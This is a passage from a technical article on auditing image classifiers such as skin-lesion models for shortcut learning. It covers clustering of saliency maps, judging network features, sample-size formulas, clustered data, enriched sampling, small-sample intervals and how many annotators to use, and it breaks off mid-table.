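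That helps only if the clustering separates the shortcut from everything else, and a recent retest suggests that it often doesn't. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender applied SpRAy to small datasets with known shortcuts, most of them with 1,000 images. When the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background, nearly all the group labels were right. For face photographs in which a bold watermark usually went with a smile, SpRAy put 30 images into a group that should have had 10, and only six belonged there. When the shortcut was the person's gender, SpRAy produced no usable groups.

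The human effort was also larger than the number of groups implies. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable results, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and drew the group boundaries by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know about the shortcut could have done the same.

I would count one of their failures as a partial success, though. In a set of tissue images, the groups reflected a black bar that covered part of some pictures, instead of the colour difference between hospitals that the researchers were looking for. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so it was an unplanned potential shortcut that an auditor would want to know about.

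Newer versions group images by the network's internal activity. *Cluster Paths* (2025) trained a network on cat and dog photographs, with a red patch on most of the cat photographs and a blue one on most of the dog photographs. It then sorted 10,000 images by their activity at four successive layers, using two or three clusters per layer. That leaves at most 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations for a person to look at. These split almost entirely by patch colour, though the patches were a very simple shortcut to detect.

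Skin lesions are a harder test. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, clustered the saliency maps of a melanoma classifier and found a group of images with the black circle that a microscope leaves around the picture. Images with rulers were scattered across the plot and formed a group only when the researchers instead clustered the importance of the network's internal features, which depends less on the ruler's position. A person still had to decide whether each unusual group was a shortcut or a valid but rarely needed way of recognising cancer.

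Pahde and colleagues started with some examples of an artifact, then used the network's internal activity to rank the remaining images by how likely they were to contain it. The top-ranked images included some with rulers or pacemakers that the datasets' existing artifact labels had missed. An annotator can start at the top of the list, correct the labels, recompute the ranking and repeat. The number of judgments depends on how far down the list the annotator goes.

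Their approach looks for outliers, so it can miss very common shortcuts. In one dataset, an artificial timestamp was a dominant shortcut but did not clearly stand out as unusual. A small random sample of images catches common faults but misses rare ones. For the skin-lesion audit, I would do both, because looking at 20 random images adds little work to the clustering.

### Judging features once

A person can also judge the network's internal features directly. Each feature is a number that rises when a certain visual pattern is present, and the images that raise it most usually reveal the pattern. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) used this to annotate a large dataset with relatively little labour. It took 232 ImageNet classes and the five features that contributed most to each, 1,160 in total. For each feature, five crowd workers looked at the five images that raised it most and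 said whether the highlighted regions, which marked the pattern, belonged to the main object, another object or the background.

That came to 5,800 judgments, and the majority called 160 of the features spurious. "Space bar", one of the classes that the hand in the otterhound photograph brought up, was among three classes whose five features were all spurious.

Singla and Feizi then extended each verdict to the 65 images in the class that activated the feature most, and marked the region of each image where the feature was active. To check that the verdicts carried over, they showed workers the five strongest and five weakest of the 65 images and asked whether the highlighted regions showed the same thing. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), a majority said they did. The check took another 800 judgments. In all, 6,600 judgments produced marked regions on 52,521 images, or about eight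 images per judgment.

The regions were good enough to expose serious faults. A standard network recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Adding mild noise to any region marked as spurious, such as the water, reduced its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while the same noise on parts of the bird reduced it by at most 4.6 points.

Workers saw only five of the network's 2,048 features for each class. Spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so there were probably more further down. The 65 images are about 5% of a typical class, and Singla and Feizi chose them because the feature was strong in them, so we can't tell from them how common the feature is in the other 95%.

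*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) gets firmer evidence from a similar review. For each feature that a person had judged spurious, two people selected 75 images that contained the feature but not the object. If a classifier still names the object in one of these images, the auditor can tell that the classifier is wrong without a saliency map.

More recently, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) described a way to avoid judging features one by one. The auditor writes short descriptions of valid and spurious evidence. For "ox", valid evidence includes "curved horns" and "wide muzzle", while "palm tree" is listed as spurious. A second model, trained to match images with text, compares these phrases with the image patches that most activate each neuron, a single unit of the network. The auditor can then sort every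 neuron in a layer using only a few phrases. The paper also applies the method to a melanoma classifier, using the ABCDE rule, a standard guide to the visible signs of melanoma, as the list of valid evidence.

The paper describes the method as working without human input, which I think is an overstatement. Someone has to write the phrases, and a person still has to look at the neurons that match none of them, which is how Dreyer and colleagues discovered the palm trees.

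A match also doesn't prove that the neuron does much harm. The researchers generated pictures that contained palm trees, a cart or an Indian person but no ox. When a picture contained only one of these, the network's "ox" scores stayed clearly below those for real oxen. When it contained all three, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time. An auditor who had tested only the palm trees might have dismissed the problem.

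By late 2026, researchers were having a model judge the features as well. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) includes a prompt for auditing a classifier that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The judging model is given a row of X-rays with one feature highlighted and scores the feature from 0 (clear evidence of the disease) to 10 (clearly spurious), so no person has to label it. But the prompt also includes a separate score for tubes and drains, which whoever wrote it already knew to look for. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a drain in the X-ray can reveal the diagnosis.

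## How many examples must be annotated to describe a whole dataset?

An auditor can usually estimate how often a classifier relies on something outside the lesion by outlining the lesions in a random sample of photographs. The estimate's precision depends mostly on the size of the sample, not the size of the dataset, so a few hundred photographs give about as precise an estimate for an archive of two million as for one of 20,000.

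A sample can't find every case, though. Suppose the classifier relies on artifacts in 10% of the 21,804 photographs in the skin-lesion archive, or about 2,180 of them. A random sample of 384 would put the rate at roughly 10% but would contain only about 38 of the affected photographs. Removing every affected photograph before retraining would require annotating all 21,804. Searching a whole dataset also requires annotating all of it, as the dermatologist could do when Boggust and colleagues sorted and filtered a fully outlined set of lesions.

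Sorting a sample of photographs by alignment score can also reveal patterns, if they are common enough. Among 600 outlined photographs, a pattern that occurs in 5% of the dataset appears about 30 times, often enough to stand out after sorting. A pattern that occurs in 0.2% of the dataset appears about once, so nobody would recognise it as a pattern. Annotating the entire dataset therefore makes sense for finding individual cases and rare patterns, but it usually wastes the annotators' time if the goal is to measure how common a problem is.

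### Rates and average scores

Different random samples of N examples give slightly different estimates of p, the share of all examples that show a fault. The standard error measures the typical size of those differences, and for a rate it is √(p(1 − p)/N). About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so an auditor who wants a margin of error d sets d equal to 1.96 standard errors and solves for N:

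N = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If the fault occurs in about 10% of examples, estimating its rate to within 3 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03², or about 384 examples. Cutting the margin to a third, or 1 point, takes nine times as many examples, about 3,460.

The formula requires a guess at p, the quantity the auditor is trying to measure. A small pilot can provide that guess. Without a pilot, the safe choice is 50%, because p(1 − p) is largest there. A margin of 3 points then requires about 1,070 examples.

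For an average score such as mean IoU, the standard deviation s of the individual scores replaces √(p(1 − p)):

N = (1.96 × s / d)²

With a standard deviation of 0.25, a margin of 0.02 takes about 600 outlined images and a margin of 0.05 takes 96. Averages tend to need fewer examples than rates because partial scores vary less than zeros and ones. A score between 0 and 1 never needs more examples than a yes-or-no measure with the same average. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models also used the yes-or-no formula for fractional scores, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

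The difference is large in practice. André, Heitz and colleagues (*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, 2026) simulated test sets of different sizes from the real results of 19 models on each of 24 medical imaging tasks. Half of the tasks involved outlining structures such as tumours, and half involved classifying images. A 95% interval with a total width of 0.1 (0.05 on each side) typically took about 50 images for outlining and 250 for classification. Halving the width took about 250 images for the mean Dice score, a measure of overlap closely related to IoU, and about 1,000 for balanced accuracy.

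Those Dice figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.2. An auditor should check that value before using it, because André and colleagues scored outlines that models had learned to draw, and saliency maps are often much less tidy. Outlining 30 images first gives a rough value of s for the skin-lesion audit, and those images can count towards the final sample if the auditor chose them at random.

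Many published studies use test sets too small to compare models with similar scores. *How precise are performance estimates for typical medical image segmentation tasks?* (2022) surveyed a year of papers in one journal and found a median of 21 images in the independent test sets. André and colleagues cite a median of 62 for papers at a major conference in 2023. With a standard deviation of 0.25, those sizes give margins of about 0.11 and 0.06, so a difference of 0.05 between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

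Comparing two models on the same images requires fewer images than using separate sets, since some images are hard for both models. Suppose each model's IoU has a standard deviation of 0.25. With separate sets, an auditor needs about 1,200 images per model to estimate the difference between their averages to within 0.02. If both models process the same images and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, 600 images are enough for both. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in uncertainty. For alignment scores, it also saves annotation because the two models can share one set of outlines.

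### Small datasets

When the sample is a sizeable part of the dataset, the auditor can do with fewer examples. With M examples in the dataset, the finite-population correction is:

corrected N = N / (1 + (N − 1)/M)

For a dataset of 2,000 examples, the required sample falls from 384 to 384 / (1 + 383/2,000), or about 322. For the skin-lesion archive it falls only to 377, so the correction makes little difference.

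The correction applies only if the auditor wants to describe that particular dataset. Someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier usually cares about future patients, and the 2,000 photographs are only a sample of the cases it will be used on. The uncorrected formula is then the right one, because even annotating all 2,000 would leave some uncertainty.

### Subgroups

A model can have a low overall failure rate and still perform badly for one group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) derives how large that group can be. If the model fails at a rate p₀ on everyone else and at a higher rate p₁ on the group, the overall rate stays below a limit t as long as the group's share of cases is below (t − p₀)/(p₁ − p₀). For example, if a skin-lesion classifier failed on 50% of patients with dark skin and 5% of other patients, its overall failure rate would stay below a 10% limit as long as patients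 with dark skin made up less than 0.05/0.45, or about 11%, of the dataset.

Checking each group separately multiplies the number of annotations needed. Estimating a rate of about 10% with a margin of 3 points takes 384 annotations per group, so ten groups take 3,840. This assumes the auditor can pick examples from each group. In a simple random sample, a group that makes up 1% of cases supplies about 1% of the examples, so getting 384 examples from that group takes about 38,400 annotations.

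Existing records often make a large random sample unnecessary. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, calculate the sample size for measuring sensitivity by dividing the required number of positive cases by their share of the population. About 11.5% of the photographs in the skin-lesion archive show malignant lesions. If sensitivity is about 90%, measuring it to within 3 percentage points takes 384 malignant lesions, or about 3,340 photographs drawn at random. But the archive already has a diagnosis for every photograph, so the auditor can draw 384 malignant ones directly. To estimate an overall rate afterwards, the auditor has to weight each group by its true share of the dataset.

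Comparing two groups takes more examples than describing each one separately, because the estimates for both groups are uncertain. If both rates are near 10%, measuring the difference to within 3 points takes about 768 examples from each group. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) bases sample size on statistical power, the chance that an audit detects a real difference, and also covers groups of unequal size.

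Examining more groups also increases the chance of error. With ten independent 95% intervals, there is a 40% chance that at least one misses the true rate. Using 99.5% intervals lowers that chance to about 5% but roughly doubles N, to 790 per group.

Combinations such as older women with dark skin soon have only a handful of examples each. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) fits one statistical model to all the groups, so that the estimate for a small group also uses data from the others, and reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 examples. This helps when nobody can collect more data. But the method works best when performance follows a pattern across groups, and it could smooth away the effect of a shortcut that affects only one unusual combination.

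### Several images from one patient

The formulas so far assume that each example is independent of the others. Four photographs of one patient's back share the same skin, camera and clinic, so the fourth adds less information than a photograph of someone new. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of images per patient, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if images of the same patient are no more alike than images of different patients and 1 if all images of the same patient give the same result. With four images per patient and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9. An auditor who needs the precision of 384 independent images has to annotate about 730.

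The loss of effective sample size can be much greater. *Are arch width measurements from Invisalign arch width tables reliable?* used 840 pairs of dental measurements, 24 from each of 35 patients. Measurements from the same patient were correlated, with intraclass correlations between 0.37 and 0.46, so the 840 pairs gave only as much information as about 72 to 88 independent pairs.

Text has the same problem. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times larger. Because the number of examples needed grows with the square of the precision, the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. The increase in standard error varies a lot between datasets. On another reading test, with 3,498 questions in 1,045 groups, it was only 10%.

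Researchers often treat related examples as independent, which makes their results look more precise than they are. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection*, a review of systems that detect tooth decay, found that many reports did this with several teeth or images from one person.

In a shortcut audit, the number of clinics may matter more than the number of patients. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that when people within a site are very similar, the effective sample size approaches the number of sites. Suppose each clinic uses one camera attachment, and some attachments leave a dark ring at the corners of the image. Then 5,000 photographs from two clinics provide little more than two observations of the ring. The auditor would do better to take one image per patient and add clinics before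 adding patients.

### Oversampling suspicious examples

Random sampling is inefficient for rare faults. Estimating a rate of 0.2% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 7,670 random examples, nearly all of which lack the fault. Enriched sampling draws more of the examples that seem likely to contain it.

Suppose software flags 500 photographs out of 10,000 because they have a brightly coloured area near the edge. The auditor annotates 250 flagged and 250 unflagged photographs, each set chosen at random.

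| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs in the dataset | 500 | 9,500 |
| Photographs annotated | 250 | 250 |
| Annotated photographs with the fault | 100 | 5 |
| Photographs that each annotated one represents | 2 | 38 |
| Estimated photographs with the fault | 200 | 190 |

The fault appears in 105 of the 500 annotated photographs, or 21%. But the auditor sought out suspicious cases, so each annotated photograph must be weighted by the number of photographs it represents. This gives an estimate of 390 faulty photographs in 10,000, or 3.9%.

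The auditor now has 105 examples of the fault to study, instead of the 20 or so that a random sample of 500 would contain. But the estimated rate is hardly any more precise, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way, because the five faults found among the unflagged photographs make up almost half of the estimate. Finding one more or one fewer there would change the estimated number of faulty photographs by 38.

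A filter that missed fewer faults would reduce the margin. If only 0.1% of the unflagged photographs had the fault, the expected margin would fall to about 0.5 points, against 1.3 for random sampling. But the auditor would have trouble showing that the rate was this low. A sample of 250 unflagged photographs would usually contain no faults, and by the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 1.2%.

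Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, give each example its own probability of selection. An example five times as likely to be selected as under random sampling gets one fifth of the weight. They base the probabilities on signals such as the classifier's uncertainty and also divide the data into groups. On handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave roughly the precision of 900 random ones. On a small breast-cancer dataset, poorly matched probabilities alone were slightly less efficient than random sampling, at 0.92 times its efficiency. Adding the groups raised this to 1.65 times.

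These gains apply to finding wrong answers and may not carry over to finding answers that rely on the wrong evidence. A classifier that relies on coloured patches is likely to be confident, and usually right, when a patch is present, so sampling the cases where it is unsure would show annotators fewer of the images where it uses the shortcut. Sampling has to use a signal related to the suspected fault, such as unusual colours or a saliency map concentrated near the edge of the image.

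Every example also needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a type of case that never enters the sample. A similar problem arises in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which makes a language model fail more often so that a batch of about a thousand outputs contains enough failures to study. Reweighting those failures can estimate the original model's failure rate, but the paper uses this estimate only as a cross-check. The estimate is unstable when a few failures carry most of the weight, and it misses failures that the altered model rarely produces.

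### Fewer than 100 examples

The margin formulas rely on an approximation that is inaccurate in small samples. If an auditor examines 20 images and finds no faults, the estimated rate and its standard error are both zero, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. If two of the 20 show a fault, the interval runs from −3% to 23%.

The Wilson interval, an alternative for rates, doesn't have this problem. It includes every true rate reasonably compatible with the sample, with the standard error calculated from each candidate rate. For no faults in 20 images it gives 0% to 16%, and for two faults, 3% to 30%.

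The approximation is still slightly off in samples that many researchers would consider adequate. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true rates and found that 95% intervals based on the approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 examples. They found that the usual correction for clustered examples also fails in small samples. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

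*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a software package that chooses statistical methods for small evaluations. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 examples. The same minimum applies to the human labels when an audit combines them with a model's judgments. Arawjo needed a cutoff and based this one loosely on simulations, so having 15 examples does not ensure reliable results. For 15 to 100 examples, the package uses Wilson intervals for yes-or-no results and "logit-t" intervals for continuous scores. The logit-t method rescales the scores to keep the interval between 0 and 1.

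Arawjo also advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 examples. The bootstrap draws thousands of new samples from the existing one, with repetition, and uses the spread of their averages as the interval. In Arawjo's simulations, these intervals were too narrow in almost every setting.

André and colleagues judged the bootstrap more favourably. Its most common version, the percentile bootstrap, was the most robust method across their medical imaging tasks. For average overlap scores from ten images, bootstrap intervals contained the true value 88–89% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the t interval, the standard small-sample method. By 50 images, the gap had nearly closed. For accuracy, Wilson intervals had a meaningful advantage only below about 25 images.

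Part of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Arawjo's tests included awkward cases, such as scores with many zeros, and gave weight to each method's worst performance, while André and colleagues mostly describe typical performance. Alignment scores may well contain many zeros, because every saliency map that misses the outline completely gets an IoU of zero. For an audit with fewer than 100 outlines, Arawjo's advice is the safer choice. No method makes a tiny sample informative, though. With ten images, André and colleagues found intervals about 0.5 wide for classification, which is half the scale.

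The simple formula is good enough for planning. When Whittle and colleagues repeated their calculations with a better interval, the required numbers of examples barely changed. The number for accuracy, for example, fell from 385 to 384.

### Sample sizes for clinical prediction models

Medical statisticians have more detailed rules for models that predict a patient's risk. An external validation study tests such a model on patients whose data weren't used to develop it. A traditional rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients who had the predicted event and 100 who didn't, or 200 of each to draw a curve of predicted against actual risk.

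Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue that these numbers can be too small or wastefully large, because the right number depends on the model and the patients. For a yes-or-no outcome, they calculate N separately for four measures and use the largest:

- The observed/expected ratio compares the number of events that happened with the number the model predicted.
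- The calibration slope is 1 if the predicted risks are spread correctly, and below 1 if high predictions are too high and low ones too low.
- The c statistic is the probability that a patient who has the event received a higher predicted risk than one who doesn't.
- Net benefit weighs the patients whom the model correctly selects for treatment against those it selects unnecessarily.

The auditor has to supply the expected share of patients with the event, the expected performance, the likely distribution of predicted risks and the desired interval widths. Riley and colleagues suggest starting from the results of the study that developed the model.

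One worked example is a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate, as about 43% of them did. Estimating the observed/expected ratio required 423 patients, the c statistic 347, and net benefit up to 407. The calibration slope required the most, so the study needs at least 949 patients, about 408 of whom would deteriorate. If 5% of patients are likely to have missing data, the number to recruit rises to 999.

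They also simulated studies with only 100 patients. Even though the simulated model was perfectly calibrated, in some of these studies patients with a predicted risk below 5% appeared to have an actual risk of about 30%. Narrowing the interval for the calibration slope from 0.3 to 0.2 raised N to 2,137 but improved the curves only slightly, and Riley and colleagues thought the extra patients would be hard to justify.

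Whittle and colleagues extended the case to a model that sorts patients into high and low risk at a fixed cutoff. With a cutoff of 10% and intervals 0.1 wide, estimating sensitivity required 42 patients, while estimating the negative predictive value (the share of "low risk" patients who don't deteriorate) required 933. Narrowing the interval from 0.1 to 0.08 raised the latter number to 1,457.

A newer analysis of the same COVID-19 model recommends fewer patients. The standard calculation gives an expected interval width, but chance can make the actual interval wider. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, found that 1,181 patients would give a 90% chance of meeting every precision target. They also estimated how much the study would improve decisions about using the model, measured as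 the expected gain in net benefit. Going from 522 patients to 1,181 added only 8.8% to that gain, so they recommended 522. The larger sample is for describing the model's calibration precisely rather than deciding whether to use it.

These studies need only each patient's outcome, which hospital records often contain. An auditor who also wants a mean IoU for an image-based model could outline a random 600 of the same patients' images. Calculating N for each question and taking the largest also works for evidence audits, but the auditor needs only enough expensive annotations to answer the questions that depend on them.

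| Audit question | Approximate N |
|---|---|
| How common is a fault that affects about 10% of examples, to within 3 points? | 384 |
| The same, to within 1 point | 3,460 |
| The same, to within 3 points, for a fixed dataset of 2,000 | 322 |
| The same, to within 3 points, in each of ten subgroups | 3,840 |
| The same, to within 3 points, with four images per patient and a correlation of 0.3 | 730 |
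| How much does the rate differ between two groups, to within 3 points? | 768 per group |
| What is the mean IoU, to within 0.02, if its standard deviation is 0.25? | 600 |
| The same, to within 0.05 | 96 |
| How much do two models differ in mean IoU, to within 0.02, on the same images (correlation 0.5)? | 600 |
| How common is a fault that affects about 0.2% of examples, to within 0.1 points? | 7,670 at random; possibly far fewer with a good filter |
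| Are a clinical model's predicted risks accurate? | 949 in the COVID-19 case of Riley and colleagues |
| Which examples in the dataset have the fault? | All of them |

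## How many people must annotate each example?

Annotators make mistakes, which the sample-size formulas don't account for and a bigger sample doesn't remove. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier chooses between two possible answers and is right on 95% of images, while the labels are right on 90%. If the two kinds of error are independent, the classifier and the label are both right on 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of images. They are both wrong on another 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, where they also match because there is only one wrong answer. The classifier therefore appears to be 86% accurate, and even a perfect classifier would appear to be only 90% accurate.

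An auditor who knows the label accuracy, q, can work backwards:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

Here that gives (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.95. However, q is hard to know. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites a research estimate that roughly 5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong, but the rate could be much lower or higher for a new annotation task.

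Annotation errors distort an estimate more when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose 2% of images contain a fault, and annotators judge 90% of images correctly whether or not the fault is there. Among 1,000 images, they catch 18 of the 20 with the fault and wrongly flag 98 of the other 980. The apparent rate is 11.6%, nearly six times the true rate.

The usual way to reduce annotation errors is to ask several people to label each example and keep the majority answer. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently, all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 72.9%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time.

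| Annotators per image | Majority is right | Measured accuracy of a 95% accurate classifier | Measured rate of a fault in 2% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 86.0% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 92.5% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 2.8% |

For rare faults, it is cheaper to have a second person recheck only the 116 images that the first one flagged than to have five people annotate every image. If the second person is also right 90% of the time, about 16 real cases and 10 false alarms remain flagged, for a rate of 2.6%. This takes 1,116 judgments instead of 5,000. The result is close to the true rate partly by luck, since the four missed cases offset some of the remaining false alarms. Nobody rechecks the images that the first annotator passed.

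### When annotators make the same mistakes

Voting works this well only if annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 80% of the images are easy and everyone gets them right, while the other 20% are so unclear that each annotator has only a 50% chance of being right. Each annotator is still right 90% of the time overall. But a majority vote on the unclear images also has a 50% chance of being right, so the majority is right 90% of the time too, whether there are three annotators or 101. If the unclear images are misleading, voting makes things worse. When each annotator has a 30% chance of being right, a majority of three has only a 22% chance.

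Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate three sources of error that call for different remedies:

- Some examples are hard for everyone. In "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", the grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk.
- Some annotators have stable tendencies. One without medical knowledge may wrongly reject the same true claim about vitamin D every time.
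- Anyone can slip. A tired annotator may label a claim correctly in one session and wrongly in the next.

Adding annotators averages out occasional mistakes. It also averages out an annotator's consistent tendencies if the new annotators don't share them. Five dermatologists who trained at the same hospital may all have learned to leave the same border zone out of their outlines, and averaging those outlines wouldn't restore it. For examples that are hard for everyone, the auditor needs better information, such as a biopsy result or clearer instructions, rather than more annotators.

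The classifier and the annotators can also make the same mistakes. If the classifier is 95% accurate and the labels are 90% accurate, the measured accuracy could be anywhere from 85%, if the two never err on the same image, to 95%, if every classifier mistake falls on a wrongly labelled image. A classifier that had learned to copy the annotators' mistakes exactly would score 100% while being right 90% of the time.

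Some overlap of this kind is likely, because examples that confuse people often confuse models too. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) gives an example in which language models did the labelling. A second labeller disagreed with the original labels on 37 of 1,065 test items. The classifier matched the original labels on 86.9% of all items and matched at least one of the two labellers on 88.0%, so it matched only the second labeller on about 12 of the 37 disputed items. Judged by the original labels, its error rate was therefore at least 32% on the disputed items, compared with 13% overall.

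Label errors also limit how high a score can meaningfully go. For *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a caller has finished speaking, one listener checked 197 clips. The labels were right 99.3% of the time where two labelling sources had agreed, and 93.5% where they hadn't. Weighted by how common each case was, that came to 97.1%, so a model scoring much higher than this would have been reproducing label errors. The best model scored 86.1%, which means that label quality was not yet the main problem. (Three of the listener's own verdicts also turned out to be wrong.)

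### Measuring agreement

An auditor who can't observe label errors directly can estimate how common they are from how often two annotators disagree. If each annotator is right with probability q and they err independently, they disagree on a fraction 2q(1 − q) of yes-or-no questions. If they disagree on 18% of images, then each is right about 90% of the time. This estimate is optimistic because mistakes that both annotators make count as agreement.

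Raw agreement can also be high by chance, which is why Brandl and Eberle used Cohen's kappa for rationales. Its formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two dermatologists each call 10% of lesions malignant and agree on 90% of all lesions. They would agree on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% by chance alone, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Kappa is much lower than 90% because it reflects how often they disagree about malignant lesions. Of every 100 lesions, 15 are called malignant by at least one dermatologist, but only 5 by both. If each had called half of the lesions malignant, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

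Kappa suits categories. For outlines, Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, prefer the Dice score because kappa doesn't capture how far two shapes overlap. For outlines A and B,

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

Dice is always at least as high as IoU, and either can be computed from the other: IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice). A Dice score of 0.80 corresponds to an IoU of 0.67.

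Abhishek and colleagues assembled 5,111 outlines of 2,394 lesions from the ISIC archive, drawn or approved by 15 annotators. Most of the images had two outlines. The average Dice score between outlines of the same lesion was 0.79 for benign lesions and 0.75 for malignant ones (IoUs of roughly 0.65 and 0.60). Scores varied widely. On 818 images the score was above 0.90, and on 23 the outlines didn't overlap at all.

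Some of this disagreement comes from how people made the outlines. Annotators traced the border by hand, set the parameters of a tool that fills in the lesion, or accepted an outline that software had drawn. Outlines made with the same tool tended to agree more. *IMA++* (2025), which describes the same dataset, also cites earlier evidence that expert dermatologists prefer tighter outlines. Before paying for more annotators, an auditor can reduce these differences by having everyone use the same tool and follow the same rule about how much surrounding skin to include.

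The overlap between experts is a reference point for judging a model's score. If two dermatologists' outlines have an IoU of 0.65, a model whose evidence exactly matched the first outline would score 0.65 against the second, so a score of 0.62 would not indicate a fault. A model can still score higher than the experts' overlap. If one dermatologist outlines 100 pixels and the other outlines those and 50 more, their IoU is 0.67. An outline of 122 pixels that lies between theirs would score about 0.82 against either.

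Few saliency maps get near that range. The tumour maps that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested had average IoUs of 4% to 15%, so expert disagreement explained little of the shortfall, and a second expert's outlines would have changed the scores little. Expert disagreement matters more when a model draws its own outlines or when the suspicious pixels lie at the border of the lesion. *RIDGE* (Maleki, Moy and colleagues, 2024), a checklist for studies of models that outline medical images, suggests comparing the model with the range of experts' outlines. It says studies typically need outlines from at least three independent experts, though there is no absolute rule.

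### More examples or more annotators?

With a fixed budget of N × K annotations, each additional annotation of an existing example leaves one fewer for new examples. Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about which is more useful.

The case for new examples follows from a simple formula. If annotators err independently, the variance of an average score (the square of its standard error) is approximately

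(variance between examples) / N + (variance between annotators on the same example) / (N × K).

With N × K fixed, the second term stays the same however the auditor divides the budget. The first term shrinks as N grows, so one annotator per example is best.

In the skin-lesion audit, suppose the IoU scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and differences between dermatologists' outlines alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.10. With 600 images outlined once each, the margin of error is 0.020. Outlining every image a second time and averaging the two scores reduces it to 0.019. Outlining 600 new images instead costs the same and reduces it to 0.014.

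*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) also found that studies of machine translation were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings for half as many documents. The researchers collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations from English into German and Chinese, with three professional translators rating every output. They simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings, and measured stability by how often a repeat of a study would preserve every significant difference between translation systems.

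They also found that stability roughly doubled for German, without any more ratings, when the same translator rated every system's version of a document, compared with assigning the versions freely. Some translators are harsher than others, but a harsh translator who rates all the systems doesn't put any one of them at a disadvantage.

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proved a similar result for choosing the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers. Label errors multiply the measured gap between the classifiers by 2q − 1, where q is the probability that a label is correct. Taking a majority vote among several labels for each example restores some of the gap. A majority of three enlarges it by at most 1.5 times, and by only 1.18 times if each label is 90% accurate. Using the same number of labels on three times as many examples, with one label each, always helps more because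 it reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The proof covers sufficiently large label budgets, and a numerical search over more than four billion combinations of settings found no exception among smaller ones.

The theorem doesn't apply when unlabelled examples are expensive, as they would be if each required a new patient, or when label errors favour the worse classifier. The second case is a real danger in a shortcut audit. If annotators tend to call lesions with surgical ink malignant, a classifier that does the same will look better than one that doesn't, and voting among annotators who share this tendency won't fix the problem. The theorem also covers only the choice of the better classifier. Label errors can still distort the measured accuracy of both classifiers and inflate the measured rate of a rare fault.

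Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, reached the opposite conclusion, that adding annotators is often more effective than adding examples. They fitted a simulator to five sets of human judgments about toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and job-related tweets. Model A's responses came from the same distribution as people's, while model B's distribution was 30% noise. The researchers varied N × K from 100 to 50,000 and K from 1 to 500, and looked for the smallest N × K that could distinguish the two models at the 5% significance level.

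They scored the models in several ways. Accuracy compares the most common human answer with the model's most common answer. Total variation compares the full spread of human answers with the model's, so a 60–40 split counts as different from a 90–10 split.

| Dataset | Accuracy: smallest budget | Best K | Total variation: smallest budget | Best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
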